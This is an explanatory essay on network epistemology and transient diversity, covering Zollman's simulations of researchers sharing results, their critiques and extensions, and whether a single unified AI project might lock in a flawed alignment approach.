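# Network epistemology and transient diversity: can a research community, or a single AI project, agree too soon on the wrong approach?

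## The question and the ideas it rests on

Network epistemology is the study of how the pattern of communication among people affects what they come to believe. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists all work on it, often using simulations that represent researchers as points and the channels through which they share results as lines. The field's best-known finding is that a group trying out several approaches to find the best one may do worse when every member hears all the results. Hearing what others have found improves each member's judgment, but when everyone hears everything, a few unlucky results can turn all the members against the better approach at once, leaving nobody to test it further.

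Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives the example of four medical researchers who can each use an old treatment, whose success rate they all know, or a new one that may be better or worse. Two of them favour the new treatment and test it. It is better, but by bad luck both trials come out slightly against it. The more confident of the two was initially 66 per cent sure that the new treatment was superior. Her own result alone would lower that to about 56 per cent, and she would run another trial. But she also hears of her colleague's result, and the two together lower it to 46 per cent. She and her colleague both switch to the old treatment, which the other two researchers already use. They learn nothing about the new treatment from using the old one, so the group has permanently lost the better treatment, although no member made a mistake in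 reasoning.

### Learning by trying

Anyone who must choose repeatedly among uncertain options faces a conflict between exploring, which means trying an option to learn about it, and exploiting, which means using the option that looks best so far. Statisticians and economists study this conflict as the bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines whose average payoffs differ and are unknown to him. He learns about a machine only by playing it, and every play on a poor machine costs him money. The problem is easy if one machine pays far more than the others. If the average payoffs are close, or if payoffs vary widely from play to play, a bad machine can look like the best one for a long time.

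In a group, everyone learns from a trial whose results are public, but only the person who ran it suffers the loss if the option was poor. In the survey chapter *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman therefore describes exploration as a public good, which individuals left to themselves may supply too little of.

Most of the models represent a researcher's opinion as a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and update it on evidence by Bayes' rule. The rule compares how probable a result is under each of the two hypotheses. In the example above, the researchers agree that a bad result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Each bad result therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by two thirds. Odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or nearly 2 to 1, fall to about 1.3 to 1 after one bad result (a credence of 0.56) and to about 0.86 to 1 after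 two (a credence of 0.46). The researcher then prefers the old treatment, because the credence is below one half. Even if the new treatment is better, the probability of two bad results in two trials is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

The damage depends on the researchers having to produce their own evidence, because their beliefs then determine what they test and therefore what evidence they get. If results about the new treatment kept arriving whatever they worked on, a run of bad luck would only delay them until later results corrected their beliefs.

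Bandit problems offer a handful of options. Other models use a search landscape of hundreds or thousands of possible solutions, where similar solutions lie near each other and height represents quality. A searcher who always moves uphill will reach the top of a smooth landscape, but may stop on a low peak in a rugged one, which has many separate peaks. A group that copies its most successful member too quickly can all end up on the same low peak.

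### Networks

A network model specifies who learns of whose results. In each round, every researcher tests the option they favour, shares the result with those they are linked to, and updates their beliefs on the results they receive. In a complete network, everyone is linked to everyone else. In a cycle, sometimes called a ring, the researchers form a circle and each is linked only to their two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle plus one member linked to all the others. That member is a hub, someone with far more links or influence than the rest.

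Density is the share of possible links that exist. Ten researchers can have 45 links among them. The complete network has all 45 and a density of 1, while the cycle has 10 and a density of about 0.22. A sparse network like the cycle still connects everybody, but news of a success travels around it slowly, through people whose beliefs change in response to what they hear. Meanwhile, researchers on opposite sides of the circle may be working on different things.

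In these models, researchers share their actual results, unlike people in an information cascade, an older explanation of how sensible people can agree on a falsehood, which economists described in 1992. Zollman's survey illustrates a cascade with a bag of red and blue marbles. People each draw three marbles in private, then announce in turn which colour they think is more common. Suppose you are fourth in line and have drawn two blue and one red, and the three people before you have all said "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two reds. Combined with your own draw, that makes the evidence even or favourable to red, and the later announcements add a little more support for red. So you say "red" too, and nobody else learns that you drew two blue marbles. A cascade fails because people see one another's choices but not the evidence behind them. The obvious remedy is to share the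 evidence, but in Zollman's medical example, sharing the evidence causes the problem.

### Agreeing too soon, and agreeing in time

Premature convergence is agreement on a worse option before a better one has been tested enough. It becomes lock-in when the group stops testing alternatives to its chosen approach, so that the faults of that approach, or the merits of the alternatives, stay undiscovered. A community that converges prematurely but keeps a few people working on the alternatives is not locked in and can still recover.

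The opposite condition is transient diversity, a term Zollman introduced in 2010. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* (2019) describes it as parallel exploration of rival approaches that lasts until the community can identify the best theory and converge on it. The eventual agreement matters as much as the exploration, because a field in which half the researchers hold on to a refuted theory forever has also failed.

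### Where the field came from

The idea that disagreement protects a scientific community predates the models. In his 1970 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn observed that scientists in a field share certain values but apply them differently, and that this variability "may serve functions essential to science." D'Agostino, in *Kuhn's Risk-Spreading Argument and the Organization of Scientific Communities* (2005), calls this one of Kuhn's most profound arguments and a neglected one. Individual differences in judgement spread the risk of choosing the wrong theory. If all scientists weighed the evidence in the same way, they would all back the same theory at the same time, and the whole field would suffer if that theory failed.

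*Learning from Neighbours*, by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal (1998), supplied a model of how results spread, which Kuhn lacked. One of its applications is farmers' adoption of new crops. In the model, people choose repeatedly between actions and learn from their own experience and that of their neighbours. In the simplest case, one action succeeds half the time and the other succeeds either more or less often, but nobody knows which. Bala and Goyal proved that in a connected society everyone obtains the same payoff in the long run. If the actions differ in quality, everyone therefore ends up choosing the same one, but the theorem leaves open whether it is the better one.

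Their most striking example answers that question for an infinite line of people, each of whom observes the person on either side. Everyone starts out favouring the uncertain action, which is actually better, and in the long run the society adopts it. This can change if everybody also observes a small "Royal Family". A long enough run of bad results there can outweigh any good results people see locally, and once everyone has switched to the familiar action, no new information appears. *Learning from Neighbors*, the 1996 version of the paper, describes the society as "locked into an inferior choice". The extra links have made a wrong outcome possible where there was none before. Bala and Goyal explained that the original line is safe because it contains people whose sources of information do not overlap. Bad luck in one neighbourhood is independent of bad luck in another, so the chance that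 it drives all of these people away from the better action shrinks exponentially as their number grows. A Royal Family removes that independence because everyone observes it. The term "lock-in" was already used in economics, and Bala and Goyal cite W. Brian Arthur's 1989 article on competing technologies, which has it in the title.

An infinite society is a poor model of a research field, and the Royal Family changes two things at once by adding links and making them unequal. Zollman therefore simulated small groups of scientists in different networks. He reported that sparser groups reached the correct conclusion more often but took longer. Philosophers now use the term "Zollman effect" for the phenomenon that a sparse network can reach the correct conclusion more often than a dense one. Its size in a given model is the difference between the two networks' success rates.

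Zollman presented his result as an answer to a problem that Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens had raised about the division of labour in science. A field needs some people to work on theories that look unpromising. Kitcher and Strevens argued that the reward system encourages this by giving credit to whoever succeeds first, so some scientists pursue a theory they believe to be wrong. Zollman's scientists always pursue the theory they think most likely to succeed, but they choose different theories because they have seen different evidence. In *Threshold Phenomena in Epistemic Networks*, Patrick Grim described the early researchers on such questions as "a small consortium of philosophers", who drew on economics, computer science, engineering and a few experiments in social psychology.

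### Alignment research and a unified AI project

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably act as intended, and they take several approaches. Some train models on human judgements of the models' answers, some try to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity, and some use AI systems to supervise other AI systems. Nobody has established which alignment approach, or which combination, would work for systems much more capable than people, and an approach with a serious fault may pass ordinary tests for years. Several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now develop frontier AI separately. A unified AI project would bring that work into one organisation, national or international, whose researchers would presumably see one another's results at once and answer to one leadership. The project would resemble the complete network, with the leadership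 added as a hub. If the network models are a fair guide, it might settle on a flawed alignment approach after some early successes and stop testing the alternatives, with no outside group at the frontier to find the fault.

### Three separate claims

The claim that a community should test several approaches does not entail that researchers should communicate less, and that second claim does not entail that several organisations are better than one. The three claims are easy to confuse, but the evidence for them differs a good deal.

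The most widely supported idea is that diversity of approaches helps. Zollman's survey reports this as a central finding for both bandit problems and search landscapes, provided the problem is difficult. When one option is plainly better, individuals find it on their own, and effort spent on its rivals is wasted. There is some dispute about how much diversity explains, and *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* examines whether it is the decisive factor in efficient inquiry.

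Cutting communication links is only one way to obtain diversity. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* groups sparse networks with other mechanisms, such as people's reluctance to change what they are doing and errors in what they pass on. A funder could produce the same spread of effort by paying for work on an unpopular theory, even if researchers still read all of each other's work. The advantage of sparse networks is also more fragile than the advantage of diversity. It does not hold for all parameter values, according to *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor. It also applies only to search problems. When the task is only to spread information already known to be good, the complete network is fastest.

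The models of Bala and Goyal and of Zollman represent individuals who do not belong to organisations. Extending what they show about sparse networks to the claim about organisations requires assuming that results travel much more freely inside an organisation than between organisations. This is often true, but rival companies read the same papers, hire one another's staff and copy whatever seems to work, and a large laboratory may contain teams that hardly know of each other. Separate organisations may have another advantage that has little to do with communication. Each has its own budget and managers, so no single decision can end all work on an approach. This argument does not depend on the Zollman effect, and someone who accepts the Zollman effect could conclude that a single organisation should keep its teams apart.

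### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of the evidence comes from agent-based models, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* describes as computational models that simulate individual behaviour to study what emerges at the level of the community. A modeller can run the same group ten thousand times with one link added, or remove a bias from every member, which no experimenter can do with people. A simulation can thus establish that a mechanism would produce a certain outcome under stated assumptions, but it can't by itself establish how often the mechanism operates in real laboratories. Zollman warned against taking the absolute success rates in his simulations too seriously, since they change with the assumed payoffs, and emphasised the ranking of the networks instead. Dunja Šešelja, in *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via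 Agent-Based Modeling*, classes most such models of science as theoretical abstractions, whose function is mainly exploratory. A theorem like Bala and Goyal's is more certain than a simulation, but it too holds only where its assumptions do.

Experiments replace the simulated agents with real people or AI agents. Zollman's survey distinguishes two uses for such experiments. They can test an assumption about individuals, such as whether people really average their opinion with the opinions of those around them, or a prediction about the group, such as whether one network really does better than another. The group prediction may come true even if individuals behave quite unlike the model, in which case the result supports the prediction but not the explanation. Laboratory groups are also small, and their tasks last minutes or hours and have an answer that the experimenter already knows.

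Historical records cover actual research, where careers and money are at stake and a mistake can persist for years. A historian can look for premature convergence in a particular field and trace how it happened. But nobody can rerun a field with fewer journals to see whether its researchers would have found the truth sooner. The known cases are also a biased sample. They include good theories that scientists abandoned and later took up again, but not those that nobody went back to, so we cannot use them to estimate how common lock-in is.

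## How sharing results can lead a community to the wrong theory

Zollman's simulations repeat the steps of his example of the four medical researchers, with larger groups and more trials. In the example, the researchers, here called Anna, Ben, Clara and Dora, have credences of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that the new treatment is better. It is in fact better, but Clara and Dora, the only two who try it, get bad results.

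Each bad result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by two thirds, so two bad results multiply them by four ninths. Ben's odds, for instance, fall from about 0.96:1 to about 0.43:1, a credence of 0.30.

| Researcher | Starting credence | Knowing only their own result | Knowing both bad results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.1796 |
| Ben | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.2992 |
| Clara | 0.51 | 0.4096 | 0.3163 |
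| Dora | 0.66 | 0.5641 | 0.4632 |

After sharing, all four credences are below one half, so nobody tests the new treatment again. The only harm sharing did was to stop Dora, who would have run another trial if she had seen only her own result. (Bayes' rule puts her credence at 0.5641 in that case; the figure of 0.5621 in Zollman's footnote is a small slip.) Clara would have stopped anyway, because her own result lowered her credence from 0.51 to 0.41, and Anna and Ben were already not testing the new treatment.

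Cutting off communication would protect Dora's next trial, but then she could never tell the others if the treatment turned out well. A ring of four, in which each person shares results only with their two neighbours, can solve both problems if Dora sits between Anna and Ben, opposite Clara. Dora then does not hear of Clara's bad result, so she keeps a credence of 0.56 and tries again. She has a 60 per cent chance of a good result, which would raise her credence to 0.66, and Anna and Ben would hear of it. A second bad result would lower it to 0.46, and the group would lose the treatment. Over all possible sequences of results, Dora has at least a one-in-three chance of never giving up, compared with no chance once everyone has shared their results. If she sits next to Clara, the ring does not help, because she hears of Clara's bad result.

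### The general model

The simulations replace the two treatments with options A and B. Option A is known to succeed half the time. Option B succeeds with probability 0.5 + e, where e is a small positive number, but the researchers know only that its success rate is either 0.5 + e or 0.5 − e. Each researcher starts with a random credence between 0 and 1 that B is the better option. In each round, researchers with a credence above 0.5 try B n times, and the others try A n times. They then share their numbers of successes with the researchers they are linked to, and everyone updates their credence. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, use the same model to study propaganda, and compare the researchers to doctors, some of whom try a new treatment while others stick with a more conservative approach.

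If a researcher tries B n times and has k successes, everyone who learns of this changes their odds in favour of B as follows:

new odds = old odds × ((0.5 + e) / (0.5 − e))^(2k − n)

The formula comes from comparing the probability of the result under each hypothesis. If B is better, the probability of k successes and n − k failures is proportional to (0.5 + e)^k × (0.5 − e)^(n − k). If B is worse, 0.5 + e and 0.5 − e swap places. Dividing the first expression by the second gives (0.5 + e) / (0.5 − e) raised to the power k − (n − k), which is 2k − n. *Comment on “Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization”*, a blog post that rebuilds a related model in Python, does the same calculation in a few lines of code.

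The exponent is the number of successes minus the number of failures. Suppose e is 0.1 and a doctor treats ten patients with B, of whom six recover. The exponent is 2 and the ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so the odds rise by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25. A researcher who was undecided would now have a credence of 0.69. If four patients had recovered, the odds would have fallen by the same factor, and her credence would be 0.31. Zollman's medical example fits the formula with e = 0.1 and a single trial per researcher, so one failure gives an exponent of −1 and multiplies the odds by two thirds.

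Results from different people combine by multiplication, so hearing of three batches of ten trials has the same effect as running one batch of thirty. The order in which results arrive doesn't change the final credence, but it matters to the group because a researcher whose credence falls below 0.5 early on stops testing B, and the later good results that would have corrected her may never be produced.

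### When a simulation stops

In Zollman's simulations, a run ends in failure if every researcher chooses A, and in success if every researcher has a credence above 0.9999 that B is better. Weatherall and colleagues suggest a slightly lower threshold for success, 0.99, and so does *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023), a later simulation study of the same model. In principle a group could go on for ever without reaching either outcome, but none of Zollman's did.

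Once every researcher has chosen A, none of them will switch to B. A succeeds half the time whether B is better or worse, so further trials of A, however many, give no evidence about B. Zollman points out that researchers could still switch if work on A also gave evidence about B. In many sciences it does, because an experiment designed within one theory can produce a result that only a rival theory explains.

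Agreement on B is not quite final, because everyone keeps testing it and a long enough run of bad luck could still lead them to abandon it. At a credence of 0.9999, however, the chance of this is at most about one in ten thousand. The only lasting mistake the researchers can make in this model is to abandon B when it is better. If B is worse, those who favour it keep trying it, and their own results eventually bring them back to A.

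### What the model leaves out

Zollman says two of the model's assumptions are open to objection: that everybody knows A's exact success rate, and that everybody knows the few success rates B could have. He defends the first by comparing his model with the philosopher Larry Laudan's account of theory choice, in which scientists should pursue the theory they expect to solve the most problems. Scientists usually have a good idea of what an established theory can do, because they have worked with it for years, but they can find out what a new theory can do only by trying it.

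Zollman relaxed the second assumption in 2010. In that version, as *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* describes it, each researcher considers every success rate between 0 and 1 and weights them using a beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two numbers. These numbers work like a tally of earlier successes and failures, and each new trial adds to one or the other. He drew both starting numbers at random between 0 and 4 and ran each simulation for 10,000 rounds. The sparser networks were again more reliable, so the result does not depend on researchers considering only two success rates.

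The model also simplifies by assuming that researchers learn from one another's results but draw no conclusions from one another's choices. If Dora's neighbour has been testing B and switches to A, Dora could infer that he has heard bad news about B from somebody further along the ring. A perfectly rational researcher would then lower her credence in B. Because Zollman's researchers ignore such clues, the ring blocks bad news more effectively than it would among people who watch what their colleagues work on. Ignoring them also keeps the calculation manageable, since a researcher who drew these inferences would need to reason about everything that everyone else might have heard.

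### How hard the problem is

In the original simulations, B succeeds with probability 0.501 and each researcher tries it 1,000 times per round. The 2007 article does not give these settings, but *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* reports them. A researcher who tries B should expect 501 successes, only one more than A would give, while chance commonly moves the count by 16 in either direction. About 46 per cent of batches therefore contain fewer than 500 successes and count as evidence for A, the worse option. Another 2.5 per cent contain exactly 500 and leave everyone's opinion unchanged. The remaining 51 per cent favour B.

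Each batch is also weak evidence. A batch with 501 successes raises an undecided researcher's credence that B is better from 0.5 to 0.502. A batch with 485, which is ordinary bad luck, lowers it to 0.47 instead. To reach a credence of 0.9999, she needs to see about 2,300 more successes than failures. B produces an average surplus of two per batch, so this takes around 1,150 batches, or more than a million trials. Until then, luck affects her credence far more than B's real advantage does.

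Even if ten researchers all try B and share everything, the combined results of their 10,000 trials in a round favour the worse option about 42 per cent of the time. Enough rounds would almost certainly show that B is better, but the researchers may all stop trying B before then. This danger is unusually large in Zollman's setting, and the advantage of sparse networks shrinks or vanishes when B is more clearly better.

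### What the simulations found

Zollman first compared the cycle, the wheel and the complete network in groups of different sizes, running each network 10,000 times. At every size he tried, the cycle found the better option more often than the complete network did. The wheel's success rate fell between the two. With ten researchers, the success rate was about 89 per cent when each shared results with all nine others (the complete network) and about 97 per cent when each shared them with only two neighbours (the cycle).

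The cycle and the complete network are extreme cases, and something other than the number of links might have caused the difference between them. Zollman therefore tested every possible network of three to six members, again with 10,000 runs for each. There are 112 different ways to link six people so that everyone is connected, directly or through others. The success rates of these six-member networks lay between about 80 and 90 per cent. Of the standard network measures he used, density best predicted success, and denser networks did worse.

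The only other measure that noticeably improved the prediction was clustering, the extent to which a person's neighbours are also linked to each other. More clustering went with less success. This makes sense if the aim is for researchers to see different evidence. When Dora's two neighbours are in touch with each other, the same result reaches both of them, and all three change their opinions together.

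Four of the five most reliable six-member networks had only five of the fifteen possible links, the minimum needed to keep six people connected. Zollman therefore advises that, when accuracy matters most, communities limit information without disconnecting anyone. The networks that agreed fastest had all or nearly all of the possible links.

The density of links in a network gives a fair first estimate of a group's reliability, but the network's shape also matters. *Ignorance in Social Networks* reports that false or undecided opinions persist to different degrees in networks of different shapes, even when the networks have the same overall connectivity.

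### How bad luck spreads

In a complete network everyone sees the same results, so everyone multiplies their odds by the same factor in each round. Their credences rise and fall together, and whoever starts out most optimistic about B stays the most optimistic. She is the last to give up on B, so the group fails exactly when she gives up. This is true of a group of any size, although a larger group produces more data and is more likely to include someone who starts out very optimistic.

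Her chance of giving up on B when B is better can be calculated from her starting credence. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.9 that B is better. If B is worse, her credence is certain to fall to 0.5 eventually, because she keeps testing B until it does. If B is better, her credence falls to 0.5 with some unknown probability f. At 0.5, the two hypotheses are equally probable given the evidence, so 0.9 × f must equal 0.1 × 1, and f is one ninth. For a starting credence of c, the chance is (1 − c) / c. The true figure is slightly lower, because a batch of results usually carries her credence some way past 0.5 instead of exactly to it.

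The most optimistic of ten researchers with random starting credences typically starts at about 0.91. Averaging the formula over all her possible starting credences gives the group a failure rate of about 11 per cent, in line with the simulations. For a hundred researchers it gives about 1 per cent, which also fits the result in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, where complete networks of that size succeeded in 99.12 per cent of runs.

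Suppose instead that the ten researchers never communicate. On average, five of them start below 0.5 and never try B. By the same formula, about two more try it and give up after bad luck, which leaves three who learn that B is better and seven who use A for ever. Each researcher has roughly a 69 per cent chance of ending up with A, but their luck is independent, so the chance that all ten do is 0.69^10, or less than 3 per cent. At least one researcher therefore almost always learns that B is better, but without communication those using A never find out.

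The cycle combines the advantages of both arrangements. Researchers on opposite sides of the ring see different results for a long time, so unlucky results on one side do not stop researchers on the other from testing B, the better option. Separate neighbourhoods protected Bala and Goyal's infinite line in a similar way. If a few people persist with B, some of their neighbours see the results and start testing it too, which produces results for people further away. Even if only one researcher is still testing B, the whole community can return to it, provided she keeps testing it long enough.

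Zollman looked for this mechanism by comparing 100 runs of the complete six-member network with 100 runs of the most reliable one, which was sparse. He found that the sparse network had more "inertia". When the people testing B got worse results than they should have expected, about four times as many researchers changed their choice in the complete network as in the sparse one. When only one person was still testing B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round.

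Zollman attributes the second difference to the researchers' credences, which were closer to 0.5 in the complete network. In both networks, the last tester produces only one new batch of results, and bad luck is equally likely. But in the complete network she has already heard all the bad results that made her colleagues give up. Those results have lowered her own credence, so one more disappointing batch may be enough to make her switch. In a sparse network, her colleagues may have given up because of results she never heard. If her own trials have gone well, she can still be confident, and it takes several bad batches to change her mind.

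This can happen even if nobody is biased, careless or deferential. *Ignorance in Social Networks* treats the simulated researchers' rationality as an idealisation, like a physicist's frictionless plane, that helps to isolate causes. If a community of perfect reasoners can remain ignorant of the truth, at least some ignorance must come from the community's structure rather than its members' failings. The argument establishes that structure alone can cause the error, but not how often it does so among real scientists, who also have failings.

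Results that favor the better option spread around a cycle just as slowly as misleading ones, so a cycle takes many more rounds than a complete network to agree on that option.

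## When the effect disappears or reverses

Zollman claimed that the cycle would remain the most reliable of his three networks, and the complete network the least, at any setting of his model. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor tested this in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* by running the same model over a much wider range of settings. They raised B's success rate from 0.501 to as much as 0.7, and used batches of one to several thousand trials and groups of 4 to 100 researchers. They ran the cycle and the complete network at least 10,000 times at each setting. The cycle had a noticeable advantage in only a small part of this range.

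### Misleading batches become rare

In a 2016 draft of the paper, which used six researchers and batches of 1,000 trials, the cycle succeeded about 2 percentage points more often than the complete network when B's success rate was 51 per cent. From 53 per cent upwards there was effectively no gap. In the published version's figures for ten researchers, the gap was less than 2 points at 51 per cent and disappeared from 52.5 per cent. By comparison, the best and worst six-member networks were about 10 points apart at Zollman's setting of 50.1 per cent.

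The gap closes because bad luck becomes too rare to mislead a whole group. The figures below follow from the binomial distribution and Bayes' rule. The third column pools three batches because, on average, three of six researchers start by testing B.

| B's success rate | Chance that one batch of 1,000 favours A | Chance that three pooled batches favour A | Typical batch multiplies the odds of B by |
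|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | 45% | 1.008 |
| 0.51 | 25% | 13% | 2.2 |
| 0.53 | 3% | 0.05% | about 1,350 |

At 0.53, one typical batch raises an undecided researcher's credence from 0.5 to above 0.999. Researchers who test B find out almost at once that it is better, so shielding their colleagues from the results has no benefit. The group can still fail if all six researchers start with credences below one half, but this is equally likely in both networks.

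Smaller batches made the cycle's advantage larger. With ten researchers and a success rate of 0.51, about 35 per cent of ten-trial batches favour the worse option, compared with 25 per cent of batches of 1,000 and 2 per cent of batches of 10,000. These percentages are only part of the explanation, because a misleading batch of ten is also much weaker evidence than a misleading batch of 1,000. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that researchers need roughly the same total number of trials to reach agreement whatever the batch size. Those who work in small batches therefore reconsider more often. A doctor who reviews her records after every ten patients may drop a good treatment after a bad run that would usually average out over a thousand patients.

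The cycle's advantage over the complete network was smaller in larger groups. With 100 researchers at Zollman's original success rate, the complete network was already so reliable that the cycle could improve on it by less than one percentage point. About fifty of the hundred start out testing B, and their pooled results favour A 33 per cent of the time in the first round, compared with 44 per cent for the five testers in a group of ten. The gap can also be narrow in very small groups, because the two networks hardly differ. Among four researchers, each has two neighbours in the cycle and three in the complete network.

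The complete network was not the more reliable one at any setting of this model. Zollman's ranking may therefore hold at every setting, with some differences too small for 10,000 runs to detect. Differences that small would not justify reorganising a research field.

### Cutting links or collecting more data

Close rivals, small batches and small groups all leave researchers short of evidence. Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to respond to this shortage by withholding some of the evidence researchers have. They prefer to set standards for how much data a field needs before it accepts or rejects a theory, or to have some researchers keep investigating a theory that looks less promising. Either measure keeps the group from giving up on a theory too early while still letting everyone see all the results. In the draft, they add that bigger batches or more researchers can raise the success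 rate as much as a sparse network does, in far fewer rounds. They argue that a field that cannot collect more data has the most reason to use what its members have already found.

That last argument is less decisive than it sounds. Each researcher in a cycle sees less evidence, but the group tests B for longer and so produces more evidence about it. The main drawback of the cycle is that it takes more time. Other remedies have drawbacks too, since somebody has to pay for the larger trials or work on the theory that looks worse.

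Rosenstock and colleagues' criticism applies to sparse networks, not to transient diversity. In all the models they discuss, a community needs some period of disagreement to avoid rejecting a good theory, though it may need very little when the problem is easy.

### Researchers who explore

Researchers in Zollman's original model never try an option they think is worse. Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, dropped this assumption. Each of the eight researchers in their model usually picks the option with the better average payoff so far, but tries the other with a fixed probability ε. The safe option always has a payoff of 0. The better option has an average payoff of 1, but its payoffs vary so widely (standard deviation 9) that about 46 per cent of single trials give less than 0.

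The cycle earned more on average than the complete network when ε was low, as Zollman's earlier results would suggest, but less when ε was high. Rosenstock and colleagues tested ε at 0.05 and 0.35 and found that both differences shrank as the better option became more clearly better or its payoffs less variable. Network structure again mattered only when the problem was hard.

The reversal occurs because frequent exploration keeps producing evidence about the better option even after researchers have agreed on the wrong one, and a dense network then spreads the correction to everybody. When all eight researchers favour the safe option, the chance that none of them tries the better one in a given round is 66 per cent with ε at 0.05 and 3 per cent with ε at 0.35.

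Kummerfeld and Zollman doubted that scientists left to themselves would explore enough, because exploration is a public good. In a complete network of eight researchers, each trial of an unpromising option benefits seven others, so every researcher would rather someone else ran it. Dense communication works best when people explore a great deal, but it also reduces their incentive to explore. Kummerfeld and Zollman concluded that in some situations "actively encouraging unpopular, risky science" would improve results.

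Shared results can also encourage exploration. *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li 2021) analyses a game in which players divide their resources between developing new technologies, which everyone may then use, and profiting from existing ones. The players free-ride on each other, but each tolerates more failures than she would if working alone, because her exploration encourages others to explore and she can use what they find. Free-riding is therefore likely to be less of a problem where researchers can build on each other's discoveries than where each result only adds to the evidence on a fixed pair of options.

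Exploration also changes how much harm researchers do by deferring to each other. *The Mix Matters* uses a bandit model to study conciliation, the practice of moving one's opinion towards those of people who disagree. Conciliation slowed or damaged the group's inquiry only when researchers concentrated on the hypothesis they thought most likely to be true, and it did no harm when they explored more.

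Some researchers cannot explore freely. Holman and Bruner (2015) observe in *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* that a doctor may feel it is unethical to give a patient the drug she believes is worse just to learn more about it.

### Biased sources

Holman and Bruner mainly study what happens when one source of results is not looking for the truth. Their example is diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. By 1954, four randomised trials with more than 2,000 women had failed to show that it worked, and the largest found that it increased miscarriages. Doctors still wrote about 100,000 prescriptions a year throughout the 1960s. Holman and Bruner attribute this mainly to the manufacturers, whose representatives kept recommending the drug regardless of the evidence.

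In their model, six doctors choose between a drug that works 51 per cent of the time and a company's drug that works 50 per cent of the time. The company tests only its own drug and reports results that overstate its success rate by, for example, three percentage points. If all the doctors use the better drug, their only data on the company's drug come from the company, and it appears to work 53 per cent of the time. Eventually a doctor switches to it and starts producing honest results.

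One honest doctor is not enough to expose the company. If she treats as many patients as the company does, their combined results average 51.5 per cent, which is still higher than the better drug's 51. With two honest doctors the average is 51 per cent, and with three it is 50.75, so the better drug looks better again. The doctors then return to it and stop testing the company's drug, so the company's results for that drug are once more the only ones. Holman and Bruner conclude that a biased agent of this kind "prevents the community from ever converging to the truth".

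Communication helps here because it lets a few doctors correct the company's claims for everyone. In the second half of simulations lasting 2,000 rounds, doctors on a wheel used the better drug 42 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for doctors in a complete network. If doctors are poorly connected, more of them have to use the worse drug to find out that it is worse.

Holman and Bruner found that letting the doctors decide whom to trust was a better defence. Each doctor gave more weight to sources whose results fitted her expectations and less to those whose results were statistically surprising. With a bias of eight points, doctors with fixed links almost never settled on the better drug, while doctors who could adjust their trust prescribed it 80 per cent of the time. Large biases were easier to detect than small ones. One weakness of the method is that a doctor whose expectations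 came from the company will not find its results surprising.

In the propaganda model of Weatherall and colleagues, scientists investigate A and B as in Zollman's model, while policy makers, who start out doubting B, follow the work of some of the scientists. A propagandist reads all the scientists' results and passes on to the policy makers only those that favour A. Nobody reports a false result, yet in many simulations the scientists correctly agreed on B while the policy makers became almost certain of A.

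The better network for the policy makers depended on how many misleading results the propagandist had to pass on. When B succeeded 55 per cent of the time and each study had five trials, about 41 per cent of the studies favoured A. The policy makers did better if the scientists formed a complete network, because quick agreement gave the propagandist less time. When B succeeded 70 per cent of the time and each study had twenty trials, only about 2 per cent favoured A. The slower cycle was better in this case because it gave the policy makers more time to learn from the scientists. So on hard problems, slow debate can leave the public worse informed even though it protects scientists from error.

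A propagandist who pays for research can exploit small batches too. Suppose he has money for 1,000 trials of B, which succeeds 55% of the time. A single study of all 1,000 would have less than a one in a thousand chance of favouring A. If he instead runs 1,000 studies of one patient each, he can expect about 450 failures and publish only those.

### Models with arguments and rival theories

Besides counting successes, scientists criticise each other's theories, repair their own, and may keep working on a theory for some time after it runs into trouble. In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (2020), Frey and Šešelja changed how Zollman's model represents a theory's success, the interaction among scientists, and their choice of theory. The effect of adding links between scientists then varied strikingly with the conditions, and they found no general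 answer to whether a community should be more or less connected.

AnneMarie Borg and colleagues replaced the slot machines with arguments. In their model, a theory is a collection of arguments, and scientists gradually discover objections to it and replies to them. They prefer the theory they can defend best. Better-connected groups generally did better in these simulations, plausibly because a scientist who hears of an objection may also hear of the reply. In *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry*, Borg and colleagues also found that diversity was associated with success only under specific conditions. Rosenstock and colleagues' claim that the value of transient diversity is robust therefore holds across the bandit models they considered, but not necessarily in a model built on arguments.

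What researchers tell each other can matter as much as whom they talk to. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) distinguish a theory's predictions from the support for the theory. Their example is the eighteenth-century dispute over combustion, in which the phlogiston theory predicted that a burning substance should get lighter because it releases phlogiston, while the oxygen theory predicted that it should get heavier because it takes up oxygen.

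In one experiment, eight simulated researchers observed how much gas a burning substance absorbed, and eight others observed its change in mass. The mass increased, as the oxygen theory predicts. The oxygen and phlogiston theories predict the same uptake of gas, so the gas observers had little evidence of their own to decide between them. When the two groups shared only what they expected to observe under each theory, the mass observers came to favour oxygen and the gas observers came to favour phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups settled on oxygen.

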